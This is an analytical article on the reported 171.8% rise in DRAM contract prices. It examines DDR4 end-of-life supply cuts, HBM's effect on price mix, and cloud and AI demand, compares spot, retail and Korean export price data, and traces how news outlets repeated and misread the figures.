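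If so, the 59.1% figure for revenue growth is too high, and the case against the headline is stronger. The combined revenue of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron rose 49%, from $25.43 billion to $37.90 billion. If their average price had risen 171.8%, their shipments would have had to fall 45%.

Micron's quarterly revenue rose 84% over the year, from $5.78 billion to $10.65 billion. Its average price must have risen by less than that, because its shipments also rose in every quarter. TrendForce reported the shipment increases directly for three of the quarters. In the first quarter of 2025, Micron's revenue rose 2.7% while its average price fell slightly, so it must have sold more bits.

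### How HBM affects the average

HBM can raise the average price of DRAM even when no product becomes more expensive. HBM3e cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. When makers sell more HBM and less of other DRAM, the average price per bit rises.

TrendForce's table for late 2024 listed "HBM penetration" at 6%. Suppose this means 6% of bits, and that conventional DRAM costs $1 per unit and HBM costs $4. The average price is then $1.18. If HBM's share rises to 10%, the average rises to $1.30, a 10% increase with both prices unchanged. For a change in HBM's share alone to raise the average by 171.8%, HBM would have to make up about 74% of all bits.

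This explains why TrendForce's price forecasts were higher in all four quarters when they included HBM. In March 2025 it expected conventional DRAM prices to fall by up to 5% but the average including HBM to rise 3–8%, mainly because makers were shipping more of a 12-layer version of HBM3e. It also means the 53% upper limit calculated from revenue probably overstates how much more a typical buyer paid for the same product.

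DDR4 made up a larger share of SK hynix's sales in the second quarter of 2025. DDR4 was getting more expensive but still cost less than other products, so this shift limited the increase in SK hynix's average price. The same shift limited the increase in Micron's average price.

### Whether one chip can stand for the market

The best defence of the headline is that the DDR4 8Gb chip is an industry benchmark, so a journalist who took its price as the price of DRAM was following common practice. DRAM comes in so many types that any single price is a simplification, and this chip has a long price history. As late as November 2024, TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2024) used "mainstream chips" to mean DDR4 1Gx8.

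A benchmark chip tracks the market when makers and buyers can easily switch between it and other products. If DDR4 becomes expensive, makers produce more of it and buyers choose DDR5, which brings the two prices back together. It also helps if the chip accounts for a large part of sales. Even then, the match is only approximate. In April 2021, for example, the chip's price rose faster than that of server memory, so the benchmark overstated the increase but showed its direction and rough size.

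In 2025 these conditions no longer held. In May, TrendForce's *EOL Plans for DDR4 Products Have Led to Price Hikes* (2025) said that DDR5 had replaced DDR4 as the mainstream product. The three largest makers were planning final DDR4 shipments for early 2026, so higher prices increased supply less than they normally would. Buyers whose products needed DDR4 stockpiled it. PC makers moved towards DDR5 but couldn't redesign every model at once.

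The next table compares the chip's quarterly average price, calculated from the monthly prices in the previous section, with TrendForce's figures for PC memory.

| Quarter | DDR4 8Gb chip | PC DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | −25% | Mostly flat (forecast) |
| Q1 2025 | −8% | −13 to −8% (forecast) |
| Q2 2025 | +57% | Flat (March forecast); DDR4 alone +13 to +18% (June forecast) |
| Q3 2025 | +150% | +8 to +13% (reported) |

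In the third quarter of 2024, the base for the 171.8% figure, DRAM contract prices rose 8–13%, according to DRAMeXchange, while the chip's price fell. Data-centre demand was for DDR5 and HBM, and DDR4 shipments were declining. The low base was therefore specific to older memory.

The prices of the chip and of PC modules could also move differently within a single month. In January 2025 the chip's price did not change, but the module contracts that PC makers signed late that month were 8–13% cheaper than the month before, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jan. 2025* (2025).

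The chip's contract price was an unreliable indicator of prices even at Nanya, which specialised in older DRAM. In the second quarter of 2025, the chip's contract price rose by more than half, while Nanya's average selling price fell. Nanya may have sold a larger share of cheaper products, or many of its contracts may have predated the increases. Its revenue still grew 56% because its shipments surged.

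PC memory prices rose 8–13% in the third quarter of 2025, so the chip's price had little effect on PC makers' total costs. If all PC DDR4 had risen 150%, as the chip did, DDR4 could have made up at most about 9% of their memory spending in the previous quarter, because a larger share would have pushed the overall increase above 13% even if DDR5 prices had not risen at all. So either PC makers were spending very little on DDR4 by then, or most of their DDR4 contract prices rose far less than the price of the loose chip.

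## Why prices rose: evidence from makers, buyers and market reports

DDR4 became expensive in 2025 mainly because Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were preparing to stop making it for PCs and servers, and companies that still needed it rushed to buy. AI contributed by making other uses of the same factories more profitable. From about July, cloud providers' orders also left less DDR4 for PC makers. But direct demand for AI memory does not explain the rise well by itself, because new AI servers mostly need newer memory and DDR5 prices rose only slightly.

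### The end of DDR4 production

The makers began cutting production before they announced any exit. TrendForce reported that they reduced DDR3 and DDR4 output in the second half of 2024 because stocks were high and demand was weak. Chinese suppliers were expanding at the same time, and in late March 2025 TrendForce still described DDR4 prices as weak.

Makers then sent end-of-life notices, which tell customers when a maker will stop taking orders for a product and shipping it. Micron said in its *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), dated 25 June, that it had sent them "several months ago" to its phone, PC, data-centre and consumer customers. Han and Wu reported on 22 April, in *Samsung to end DDR4 module production by 2025*, that Samsung had told PC makers it would discontinue DDR4 modules by the end of 2025 and that final orders were due in early June. The contract price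 of the DDR4 8Gb chip rose 22% in April, its first increase of the year.

By July the Commercial Times had dates for all three companies. TrendForce News' *DDR4 Exit Timeline Unfolds for Top Memory Makers* (2025) summarised them. (TrendForce News operates separately from the firm's research team and often relays other outlets' reports, so its stories are weaker evidence than TrendForce's own surveys.)

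| Maker | Last DDR4 orders | Last DDR4 shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | June 2025 | Mid-December 2025 |
| Micron | Not given | First quarter of 2026 |
| SK hynix | October 2025 | April 2026 |

These dates did not apply to all customers. Micron planned to supply car, industrial, defence and networking customers for several more years. Advantech, which makes industrial computers, told its customers on 1 May that Samsung had announced no discontinuation for the industrial market. Advantech's *Response Measures to Samsung DDR4 IC EOL Announcement* (2025) attributed the tighter supply to short-term production cuts.

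Confusion about the deadlines may have made the rush worse. In mid-June the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ suggested that Micron's DDR4 shipments would end in two to three months, according to TrendForce News' *Micron Confirms DDR4 Phase-Out with EOL Notices* (2025). Twelve days later, Micron said they would end in two to three quarters. A PC maker that believed the shorter deadline would have had to find its last DDR4 by the end of the summer.

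The makers raised their prices soon after the notices. Samsung agreed with major customers in early May to raise prices by about 20%, according to a Korean press report in TrendForce News' *Micron Rumored to Hike DDR4 Prices by 50%* (2025). The 50% Micron increase in that headline was a rumour. In July SK hynix reportedly raised its DDR4 contract prices by about 20%, according to TrendForce News' *SK hynix Reportedly Raises DDR4/ LPDDR4X Contract Prices by 20%* (2025).

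By this time DDR4 was a small business for at least one of the three makers. Micron put it at a low single-digit percentage of revenue in the second half of its 2025 fiscal year. On expected sales of about $20 billion, 1–3% would be $200–600 million. Micron could leave that market at little cost, even though customers with DDR4 products had no alternative.

### Where the factory capacity went

A bit of HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as a bit of DDR5, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). Micron said the ratio would increase with future generations of HBM. In an earlier statement quoted by 3DTested, its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, gave about the same ratio for HBM3E and DDR5 made with the same manufacturing process.

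Part of the reason is how HBM connects its stacked dies. Micron explains that vertical connections run through the silicon and carry power and data from the bottom die to the top. These connections, and the circuits for HBM's very wide data path, take up space that could otherwise hold memory cells. Stacking also wastes good silicon, because one faulty die or joint can ruin a whole stack. For example, if each of 12 layers had a 99% chance of working, about 89% of stacks would work.

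Suppose a maker has 100 wafers of DDR5 and switches ten of them to HBM. It loses ten wafers' worth of DDR5 bits and gains as many HBM bits as about 3.3 DDR5 wafers would hold, so its total bit output falls by 6.7%. The switch can still be profitable because HBM3e cost more than four times as much as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. Each switched wafer would therefore bring in at least a third more revenue, though stacking adds cost.

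HBM orders affect DDR4 supply less directly than this example suggests. Micron makes DDR4 mostly with the older 1-alpha process and uses the newer 1-beta and 1-gamma processes for DDR5 and HBM, so an extra HBM order doesn't take a wafer directly from a DDR4 line. DDR4 loses capacity when a maker upgrades the line to a newer process. Industry sources told the Commercial Times that Micron was doing this in 2025 and would then move equipment from Taiwan to the United States, which they expected to cause a temporary supply gap.

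Pressure from HBM on factory production also eased just before DDR4 prices began to rise. Samsung's redesign of its HBM3e relieved some of that pressure in the first quarter of 2025, according to a TrendForce release reprinted in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #DDR4*. But Samsung had not moved much capacity back to conventional DRAM by late March.

Ordinary server memory also took up factory capacity. In July TrendForce reported that the three big makers' shift towards server DRAM had reduced the supply of both DDR4 and DDR5 for PCs. PC makers could therefore lose supply even to data centres that bought no HBM.

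### Why the lost DDR4 was slow to return

High prices led some suppliers to postpone their end dates for server DDR4 after demand surged in the second quarter. According to Tom's Hardware, Samsung's revised plan could leave it with DDR4 to sell for several months into 2026 if mass production continued until December 2025. But DRAMeXchange said in September that the extensions were for specific clients, so a PC maker without such an agreement might have got nothing from them. The postponements also disrupted the makers' schedules for changing products, which TrendForce said had created a short-term supply gap.

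Smaller makers couldn't fill the gap. According to TrendForce, Taiwanese companies lacked the capacity and product specifications to meet demand in full. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices rise for fourth month as DDR4 supply tightens* (2025) reported that Chinese makers, whose cheap chips had helped push prices down in 2024, were also preparing to stop making DDR4. The article described a backlog of orders far larger than the remaining factories could handle.

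New factories take years to build. In June 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from its new Idaho plant in the second half of 2027. It was spending most of its roughly $14 billion capital budget for fiscal 2025 on HBM, buildings, assembly and research. Manufacturers also had little reason to build a plant for a memory generation that most large customers were about to abandon.

Micron eventually invested in more DDR4 for the car and industrial customers it had promised to keep supplying. Its plant in Manassas, Virginia, had started production by late May 2026. TrendForce still expected the DDR4 shortage to continue, according to a headline listed by I-Connect007.

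### Cloud providers' orders for DDR4

Cloud buying became much more important between June and August 2025. At the end of June, TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Jun. 2025* (2025) attributed the rise in server DDR4 prices to the end-of-life announcements and stockpiling. It found trading concentrated among particular companies, with no widespread surge in buying.

A month later, TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Jul. 2025* (2025) named Microsoft, Alibaba, Google and Oracle as companies adding server DRAM orders. Manufacturers were moving DDR4 capacity from PC and consumer products to servers. TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Aug. 2025* (2025) reported that by the end of August, cloud providers led by Microsoft were aggressively securing long-term DDR4 orders. SK hynix had increased its supply, but TrendForce still expected large price increases in the fourth quarter.

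PC makers competed for the same DDR4, but TrendForce reported in August that suppliers could not meet most of the PC demand and that many PC makers had cut their production plans for DDR4 models. Makers of televisions and networking equipment fared even worse, because suppliers put their orders behind those for servers and PCs.

It's unclear how much of this cloud buying was for AI. In August TrendForce called DDR4 "standard" in next-generation data centres for AI computing, which would make AI a direct cause. But in July it had connected new data centres with DDR5 and explained the DDR4 orders as early restocking before production ended. The July explanation seems more likely. In June TrendForce had said new server platforms needed faster DRAM, and it expected server demand for DDR4 to ease in 2026 as DDR5 spread. Cloud providers probably wanted much of the DDR4 for servers with older designs,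 whether or not those servers ran AI.

### PC makers' early buying and US tariffs

PC makers were also buying early. TrendForce's *PC DDR4 Prices to Further Speed Up in Increment during 3Q25* (2025), published on 4 June, reported that they were aggressively securing DDR4 and had become more flexible about price, which gave suppliers the stronger bargaining position. At the end of July, analysts cited by The Asia Business Daily attributed that month's 50% rise in the chip's price to the end of production and PC makers' early restocking.

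TrendForce's forecasts show how quickly the market was changing. In June it expected PC DDR4 contract prices to rise 18–23% in the third quarter, according to TrendForce News' *Taiwan’s DRAM Supplier Nanya Tech Reportedly Pauses DDR4 Spot Price Quotations* (2025). By 9 July it had raised the forecast to 38–43%.

TrendForce expected DDR5 prices to rise only 3–8% in the third quarter, according to SemiMedia's *TrendForce sees possible pullback in DDR4 prices in Q4* (2025). If that range applies to PCs, DDR4 made up about a seventh of PC makers' memory spending, based on the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts for DDR5, PC DDR4 and all PC memory. In a market that small, a few large orders can change the price a lot.

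The early buying doesn't seem to have left PC makers with large stocks. On 30 July TrendForce described computer makers' inventories as low, and on 24 September it reported that PC makers' stocks were slightly down. The PC makers may have used what they bought, or suppliers may have refused to sell them more. Either way, their orders could still push up the price.

US tariffs added to the rush, at least in the second quarter. Washington introduced "reciprocal" tariffs on 9 April 2025 but gave most regions a 90-day grace period, due to end in early July. TrendForce's *U.S. Tariffs Spurs Surge in Stockpiling* (2025) reported that buyers and suppliers were hurrying to complete deals and shipments before then, and expected larger contract price increases as a result. In June DRAMeXchange attributed higher DDR4 contract prices to the production cuts and to buying ahead of tariff changes. In early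 July TrendForce reported that the big PC makers were still asking their manufacturers to assemble more systems and still building DRAM stocks.

Memory makers also linked demand to tariffs, with varying confidence. SK hynix told investors in July that tariff uncertainty had contributed to the large increase in customers' demand for memory, according to The Asia Business Daily. Micron said only that certain customers "may" have ordered early because of tariffs. SK hynix's most specific remark about early orders concerned NAND flash, according to Financial News, so it doesn't show how much DRAM customers bought early.

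Tariffs are a much weaker explanation for the third-quarter rise. TrendForce's *Changes in US Tariff Policies Affect Memory Market* (2025) warned in April that early orders might leave less demand for the second half of the year and weaken later price increases. But the 8Gb chip's price rose another 46% in August. Tariffs may explain why some buyers ordered in spring. However, a company worried about tariffs had as much reason to buy DDR5 early as DDR4, so they don't explain why DDR4 became so much more expensive than DDR5.

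### Sellers that held back stock

Some sellers apparently waited for higher prices. In June, Nanya reportedly stopped quoting DDR4 prices, mainly on the spot market, while suppliers in the contract market held back inventory and steadily raised prices. TrendForce News relayed this report from Taiwan's Economic Daily News, which cited unnamed industry sources. According to the newspaper, suspending quotes can make buyers expect larger increases and buy sooner, and can delay deals until the seller can get a better price.

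The evidence doesn't suggest that the big makers withheld large amounts of DDR4 for long. SK hynix sold a lot of DDR4 in the second quarter and reduced its inventory, according to TrendForce's July bulletin. The three makers' total DRAM stocks were still falling in September, though these totals include DDR5 and HBM, so they can't rule out a hidden stock of DDR4. But by late June, Micron's DDR4 was already scarce enough for the company to ration it among customers.

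TrendForce expected any such effect to fade. At the start of July it reported that suppliers were gradually releasing inventory because prices were high, and it thought DDR4 prices might begin to fall in the fourth quarter. The chip's contract price more than doubled between June and September. Delayed sales may have worsened the June shortage, but an actual shortage better explains the price rise over the next three months.

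### How far AI was the cause

This evidence can be read in two main ways. The first is that AI companies needed so much memory that they pushed up its price. The second is that the planned end of DDR4 pushed up the price, and AI mattered mostly because it gave makers a more profitable use for their factories. Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 costs soar as manufacturers pull the plug* (2025) is closer to the second reading, although it calls the increase an "AI tax", because it attributes the increase more to makers restricting supply than to any sudden jump in demand.

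TrendForce expected prices of DDR5, the memory that AI servers use, to rise by only 3–8% in the third quarter, compared with 38–43% for PC DDR4. In July, 8GB DDR4 modules for PCs became more expensive than DDR5 modules of the same size, which TrendForce called a rare "price inversion". This suggests that AI demand was not the main direct cause of the rise, because it should have raised DDR5 prices most.

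Phone memory followed the same pattern. TrendForce forecast a much larger rise for LPDDR4X, which makers were phasing out, than for the newer LPDDR5X, which also goes into AI servers. Even DDR3, a generation older than DDR4, became much more expensive on the spot market that summer. Tom's Hardware attributed this to panic buying after Samsung stopped making DDR3 in 2024 and Taiwanese makers produced little of it.

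These price comparisons are strong evidence that AI was not the only direct cause, but AI could still have had a large indirect effect. The comparisons also can't show that AI demand was weak. Makers were increasing DDR5 output while cutting DDR4, so they could fill more new DDR5 orders before its price rose sharply.

The end of production probably does not fully explain the rise in consumer DDR4 prices either. TrendForce said in June that the notices had mostly gone to PC and server customers and that consumer DRAM remained in production, although Micron's notices did cover consumer products. Yet TrendForce expected consumer DDR4 prices to rise far more than PC DDR4 prices in the third quarter. One reason was that buyers of consumer DRAM had weak bargaining power, but suppliers also gave server orders priority. Cloud buying therefore probably raised the price of memory for televisions and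 routers, even where the makers had not announced an end date for production.

The best argument for blaming AI more is that the end of DDR4 was linked to AI. TrendForce's June release attributed the makers' plans to the much higher profit margins on HBM, DDR5 and LPDDR5X. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung discontinuing DDR4 production in late 2025* likewise said Samsung was freeing capacity for more lucrative products, including HBM for AI systems. Without the AI boom, the makers might have made DDR4 for longer, and they would have had more reason to raise production again when its price doubled.

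I think this argument is right about the direction but doesn't establish the size of the effect.

Makers had reasons besides AI to leave DDR4. Tom's Hardware also pointed to the glut of cheap Chinese chips, and Micron compared its own exit to earlier changes of memory generation. DDR5 is also used in ordinary PCs and servers, so its higher margins weren't due to AI alone. DDR4 production would have ended eventually, and no source estimates how much AI hastened this.

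The timing gives a rough idea of how the causes changed. The chip's price nearly doubled from $1.35 in March 2025 to $2.60 in June, when TrendForce saw no widespread surge in server DDR4 buying. The end-of-life notices, early restocking and tariffs explain that rise fairly well. The price then rose to $6.30 by September, while cloud providers were placing larger orders and makers were diverting DDR4 to servers. Cloud demand therefore explains a larger share of the rise in the third quarter than in the second, though only some of that demand was for AI.

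### Events too late to explain the third quarter

Much of the excitement about AI memory demand came after most of the price rise. On 30 July 2025 TrendForce warned that server DDR5 stocks were building up and that DRAM prices might fall. The next day it forecast slower growth in cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and said server DRAM prices could fall as early as the end of 2025. By 29 August it saw signs of stronger demand in 2026, and some customers were ordering earlier. The chip's price had already risen 50% in July.

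Micron raised its forecasts later still. In June it expected the number of servers sold in 2025 to grow by a mid-single-digit percentage. It later raised that to 10%. In December it raised the forecast again, to the high teens, and said that customers' plans for AI data centres had sharply increased demand forecasts "over the last few months". Those months may include the end of the third quarter, but the higher forecasts can't explain the price increases in spring and early summer.

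OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK hynix came on 1 October, the day after the quarter ended. OpenAI (2025) said the two makers planned to expand production, targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts a month. Samsung (2025) described its agreement as a letter of intent and said OpenAI's demand was projected to reach up to 900,000 wafers a month. That would be around 40% of the world's DRAM output, according to Tom's Hardware.

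The companies must have been talking before October, so Samsung and SK hynix may have expected some of this demand while they were negotiating third-quarter prices, but there is no evidence that this expectation affected the negotiations. The announcement is much more relevant to prices from the fourth quarter of 2025 on, when other buyers had to plan for the possibility that one customer would want so much of the industry's output.

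## What spot, retail and customs prices show

By August and September 2026, spot quotes, shop prices and South Korean customs data all showed yearly DRAM price rises above 171.8%, from about 200% for a DDR4 kit in German shops to about 820% for the DDR4 8Gb chip on the spot market. The later dates explain much of the difference from TrendForce's figure for the third quarter of 2025, but these records also cover different products and buyers.

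### Spot prices

DRAMeXchange bases most of its spot prices on completed trades. For a few rarely traded chips, it also considers bids and offers, which are proposed prices that nobody has necessarily paid.

TrendForce's average spot price for the DDR4 8Gb chip was $5.947 on 24 September 2025, about 6% below that month's contract price of $6.30. The spot price then rose faster than the contract price. By 18 November it had reached $12.757, compared with an October contract price of $7.00. On 8 September 2026 it was $45.36, compared with an August contract price of about $25.

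The spot price rose 663% from late September 2025 to early September 2026, but the chip had already become more expensive during September 2025. TrendForce reported in November that the price had risen 158% since the start of September, which implies a starting price of about $4.94. The rise from that price to September 2026 is about 820%, more than 150 percentage points higher than the rise measured from three weeks later.

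The spot price of a 16Gb DDR5 chip rose even faster that autumn, by 307% between the start of September and mid-November 2025. DDR5 contract prices had risen only slightly in the third quarter, so the 171.8% figure was a poor guide to DDR5 prices both then and in the weeks that followed.

Spot prices may be based on very few sales. In September 2025 trading volumes were low because sellers were holding back stock and buyers were struggling to keep up. In August 2026 trading was limited because buyers and sellers couldn't agree on a price, according to TrendForce. A month later, the only DDR4 chips with tangible orders were certain branded 16Gb ones, yet the average price of the 8Gb chip rose 1.78% in a week. When so few chips are traded, a few urgent purchases can raise the average, and there is no transaction to record when a buyer rejects the price.

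This helps explain TrendForce's advice in November 2025 to watch contract prices instead of spot prices. Most large buyers were negotiating outside the spot market. Spot trading was shrinking while TrendForce's outlook for the DRAM market remained strong, so someone watching only the spot market could have mistaken unaffordable prices for weak demand.

Long-term agreements have probably made the spot market even less representative since then. Samsung has reportedly committed about 70% of its memory capacity through 2031 to such agreements, according to TrendForce's *HBM3E Spot Prices Said to Be 4–5× LTA Levels* (2026). The same report put the spot price of a 36GB HBM3e product at $2,100, four to five times what customers with long-term agreements paid. Buyers without an agreement pay the spot price, but it is a poor estimate of what Nvidia or Google pays.

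Spot prices can still indicate the direction of contract prices, but they are a poor guide to how far contract prices will move or how soon. The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Exchange Announces Statistics on the 13th* described spot prices as a leading indicator because changes in them eventually carry over into contract prices. They were a fairly good one in late 2025. Wallstreetcn's *South Korean Memory Prices Rise Again!* (2026) put the DDR4 contract price at $24 in July 2026, up 109% since the start of the year, which implies a price of about $11.50 at the end of December. The spot price had passed that level by 12 November. But in September 2025 the spot price was below the contract price, and in late October 2026 the contract price was still only $27.50, far below the $45 spot price of early September 2026.

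### Shop prices in the United States and Germany

American retail figures often come from PCPartPicker, a website that tracks what shops charge for computer parts. Tom's Hardware used the site's price history for the Corsair Vengeance RGB kit, which doubled from $91 to $183 between July and early November 2025.

On 24 August 2026 a similar Corsair kit, also 32GB and rated at the same speed, cost $401 after a $215 discount from $616, according to Tom's Hardware's *32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $400*. A slower 32GB Corsair kit cost $359.

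In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Memory prices climb 500% in 12 months* listed $392 as the best American price for a 32GB DDR5-6000 kit, well below PCPartPicker's average of $572 for this type of kit. The average had risen 429% from $108 a year earlier. The rise is almost 700% if the August 2026 average is compared with $72, the lowest price Tom's Hardware had ever tracked, but only 263% if the best August 2026 price is compared with the August 2025 average. The 500% in the article's headline is rounded up, since the largest yearly rise in its table of averages is 485%.

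The German hardware site ComputerBase has priced the same list of kits every month since 15 September 2025. Günsch's *Speicherpreise im Check* reports that by 16 September 2026 they cost 370% more on average. The Corsair Vengeance RGB kit rose from €126 to €549 (336%), while a 32GB DDR4 kit rose much less, from €69 to €210 (about 205%). The contract price of the DDR4 8Gb chip rose more than the DDR4 kit's shop price, by roughly 300% over nearly the same period.

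Prices continued to rise in the autumn. Günsch reported that by mid-October the average kit in Germany cost more than five times its September 2025 price, and that in November some kits became cheaper while others reached six times their pre-shortage price.

Sales tax complicates price comparisons between countries. *RAM-Preise* (Jakobi, 2026) lists the cheapest 32GB DDR5-6000 kits in early December 2026 at $430–440 (about €400–410) in the United States and about €490 in Germany. The American price excludes sales tax, while the German one includes 19% value-added tax. Without that tax, the German kit would cost about €412, so tax accounts for nearly all of the difference.

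### What an index of 486% means

3DCenter, another German hardware site, publishes a retail price index that sets July 2025 at 100%. It takes prices from Geizhals, a price comparison site, and leaves out eBay and Amazon Marketplace offers, according to Neowin's *DDR5 memory prices surge 440% since July* (2026). It tracks 8 to 20 products per memory type, according to Wccftech's *DDR5 Desktop RAM Prices In Germany And Japan Stagnate* (2026). The index covers asking prices in one country and doesn't show how many kits shops sold.

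The DDR5 index reached 486% in August 2026. As TrendForce explained, prices were 4.86 times their July 2025 level, which is an increase of 386%. Headlines have often misreported the index as a percentage increase. The page title of *DDR5 RAM Prices Hit New Record In August 2026* (Max, 2026) puts prices at "486% Above Baseline", although the article gives the correct multiple of about 4.9. Wccftech's *DDR5 Memory Prices Continue To Spiral Upwards In Germany* (2026) made the same mistake with the June index of 419%, as did Neowin's headline with the January index of 440%.

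The monthly changes confirm the correct reading. Khan (2026), in *Germany Witnesses The First DDR5 Price Drop In Months*, gives increases of 15.8% in October 2025, 49.5% in November, 93% in December and 27.6% in January:

1.158 × 1.495 × 1.93 × 1.276 = 4.26

Prices in January were therefore about 4.3 times those in September. To reach 440% of the baseline, they had to rise about 3% more between July and September, which fits Khan's description of a slight increase. Reaching 440% *above* the baseline would have required a 27% rise in those two months.

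Individual products can still rise by more than the index. According to Max, the price of one 64GB kit in 3DCenter's survey rose from €181 to €1,093, an increase of just over 500%.

### The delay between contract and retail prices

Retail prices lag contract prices because a module brand buys the chips some time before a shop sells the finished kit. The brand has to assemble and ship the module, and the shop may still have older stock. In November 2025 Tom's Hardware warned that the increases in contract prices would take time to reach retail in full. Jakobi expects a similar delay of several months when contract prices fall.

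The German index suggests that retail prices lagged spot prices by about two months in 2025. Between September and November, DDR5 kits became about 73% more expensive, while the spot price of the DDR5 chip inside many of them roughly quadrupled. It took until January for kit prices to rise as much since September as the chip price had risen by mid-November. The almost flat kit prices of August and September 2025 are weaker evidence that retail prices also lag contract prices, because the steep contract increases in that quarter were for DDR4.

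The delay varies, though. According to Notebookcheck, German retail prices for DDR5 hardly changed from January to June 2026, apart from a 7% fall in March, although TrendForce put the rise in server DDR5 contract prices at 53–58% in the second quarter alone. Shops may have raised prices over the winter because they expected higher costs later, or customers may have refused to pay more. Retail prices began rising quickly again in July.

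By September, finished kits cost less than their chips would at contract prices. Jakobi put the contract price of a 16Gb DDR5 chip at more than €44 that month. A 32GB kit needs sixteen, or over €700 worth, yet the 32GB DDR5 kits in Günsch's list cost between €444 and €593 with tax. Old stock bought at lower prices could explain this, and some module brands may also have paid less than the published average. Either way, subtracting a normal profit margin from a shop price doesn't give the contract price.

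### South Korea's export price per kilogram

Samsung and SK hynix export most of their output, so Korean customs data cover a large part of the world's DRAM. Korea's DRAM exports, excluding modules, averaged $92,183 per kilogram for 1–20 August 2026, up 401.0% from a year earlier, according to Korea Trade Statistics Promotion Institute figures reported by the newspaper Chosun Biz and cited by TrendForce.

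The percentage implies a price of about $18,400 a kilogram in August 2025, shortly before the autumn increases. Total export value rose even more, by 504.8% to $9.807 billion. Dividing one increase by the other shows how much of this came from heavier shipments:

6.048 / 5.010 = 1.207

The exports weighed about 21% more than a year earlier, so most of the extra revenue came from a higher value per kilogram. This is evidence that the price increases applied to actual shipments on a large scale, which spot quotes and shop listings cannot show.

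But customers buy memory for its capacity, not its weight. If an 8Gb chip costs $10 and a 16Gb chip of the same weight costs $20, the price per gigabit is the same, but a kilogram of 16Gb chips is worth twice as much. Chosun Biz noted that the capacity of a mainstream chip had doubled from 8Gb to 16Gb, though over a longer period than the year in question. Even if every exported chip had doubled in capacity between August 2025 and August 2026, the price per bit would still have risen by about 150%.

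Even if no single product costs more, a larger share of expensive products also raises the price per kilogram, just as a larger share of HBM raises the average price per bit.

Average export values can't separate price changes from changes in product mix, even when they are calculated per unit instead of by weight. Korean exports of a category that includes HBM and low-power memory fell from 682 million units in May 2026 to 592 million in July, while the average value per unit rose from $16.76 to $22.90. The rise could reflect higher prices or a shift towards expensive products such as HBM, in which one unit can contain a dozen dies.

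The Bank of Korea's export price index is a better check because it is meant to follow comparable products over time. It showed DRAM prices 270.3% higher in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Semiconductors Defy the Falling Won* (2026). The price per kilogram rose to about 5.0 times its earlier level and the index to about 3.7 times, so the first multiple is roughly 35% larger. Changes in chip capacity and product mix probably explain much of the gap. However, the dates differ by a month, and the bank's main index is in won, which had weakened over the year. If the DRAM figure is also in won, prices rose less in dollars and the gap is wider.

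Short reporting periods also make the customs price volatile. Wccftech (2026) reported a 20.9% rise for DRAM chips by comparing April with only the first ten days of May. In August 2026 the price per kilogram was 8% below the $100,198 recorded for 1–20 July, according to Max, while the German DDR5 index rose 9.2% from July to August. A few large shipments of cheaper or lower-capacity chips could lower the average customs price even if no customer paid less for the same product.

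### The percentages side by side

Each row below measures a different combination of product, market and dates, so the percentages are not interchangeable, even when they are all labelled "DRAM prices".

| Record | Product | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract survey | DDR4 8Gb chip (probable) | Q3 2024 to Q3 2025 | +171.8% |
| Spot | DDR5 16Gb chip | Early September to mid-November 2025 | +307% |
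| Spot | DDR4 8Gb chip | Late September 2025 to early September 2026 | +663% |
| US retail, one product | Corsair 32GB DDR5 kit | July to early November 2025 | +101% |
| US retail, average | 32GB DDR5-6000 kits | August 2025 to August 2026 | +429% |
| German retail, 3DCenter | DDR5 kits | July 2025 to August 2026 | +386% |
| German retail, one product | G.Skill 32GB DDR4 kit | September 2025 to September 2026 | +205% |
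| Korean customs, per kilogram | DRAM excluding modules | 1–20 August 2025 to 1–20 August 2026 | +401% |
| Bank of Korea price index | Exported DRAM | July 2025 to July 2026 | +270.3% |

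## How news coverage used the figure and the comparison with gold

Most English-language coverage of the 171.8% rise came from one Commercial Times article, and several outlets took it second-hand from Tom's Hardware. Some writers left out the quarter or the word "contract", and some used the figure in headlines for stories about DDR5. The claim that DRAM prices had risen faster than gold is true of the DDR4 8Gb chip but probably false for conventional DRAM as a whole, because gold rose about 40% over the same year.

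### Who cited whom

Tom's Hardware had published its story by 5 November 2025 and credited the number to CTEE, the website of the newspaper Commercial Times. That day Slashdot, a technology news discussion site, linked to the story. Slashdot's two-paragraph summary, *DRAM Costs Surge Past Gold as AI Demand Strains Supply* (2025), did not name the newspaper.

TweakTown cited the Commercial Times and Tom's Hardware. It seems to have used the Taiwanese article directly, because it included details that Tom's Hardware did not, such as Korean memory makers refusing to quote prices. TweakTown also attributed the gold comparison to the newspaper, while Tom's Hardware had made it without attribution.

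Fudzilla's *DRAM surges past price of gold baas* (2025) followed on 6 November and named only CTEE as its source. But it gave the same Corsair kit, the same two prices and the same earlier price increases as Tom's Hardware, in nearly the same order, so it was probably a rewrite of that story. TechPowerUp's *DRAM Prices Surge 172% YoY with No Signs of Slowing Down* and The FPS Review's *DRAM Prices Skyrocket to a Record 171% YoY Level as Shortages Continue* also cited CTEE. The number appeared on six websites, but all of them were repeating one newspaper, so they did not independently confirm it.

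The stories from Tom's Hardware, Slashdot, TweakTown and Fudzilla didn't mention TrendForce. Ngo credited TrendForce with the figure in an article for the Vietnamese outlet VnExpress on 8 January 2026. The credit is plausible, since the monthly prices that reproduce the figure come from TrendForce's price division. But TrendForce may have supplied only the prices, and the newspaper may have calculated the percentage itself.

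That week, on 3 November, TrendForce's own *DRAM Quotes Reportedly Shift to Monthly as Samsung Largely Halts Contracts* (2025) raised the forecast increase in conventional DRAM contract prices for the fourth quarter from 8–13% to 18–23%, but did not mention a 171.8% rise.

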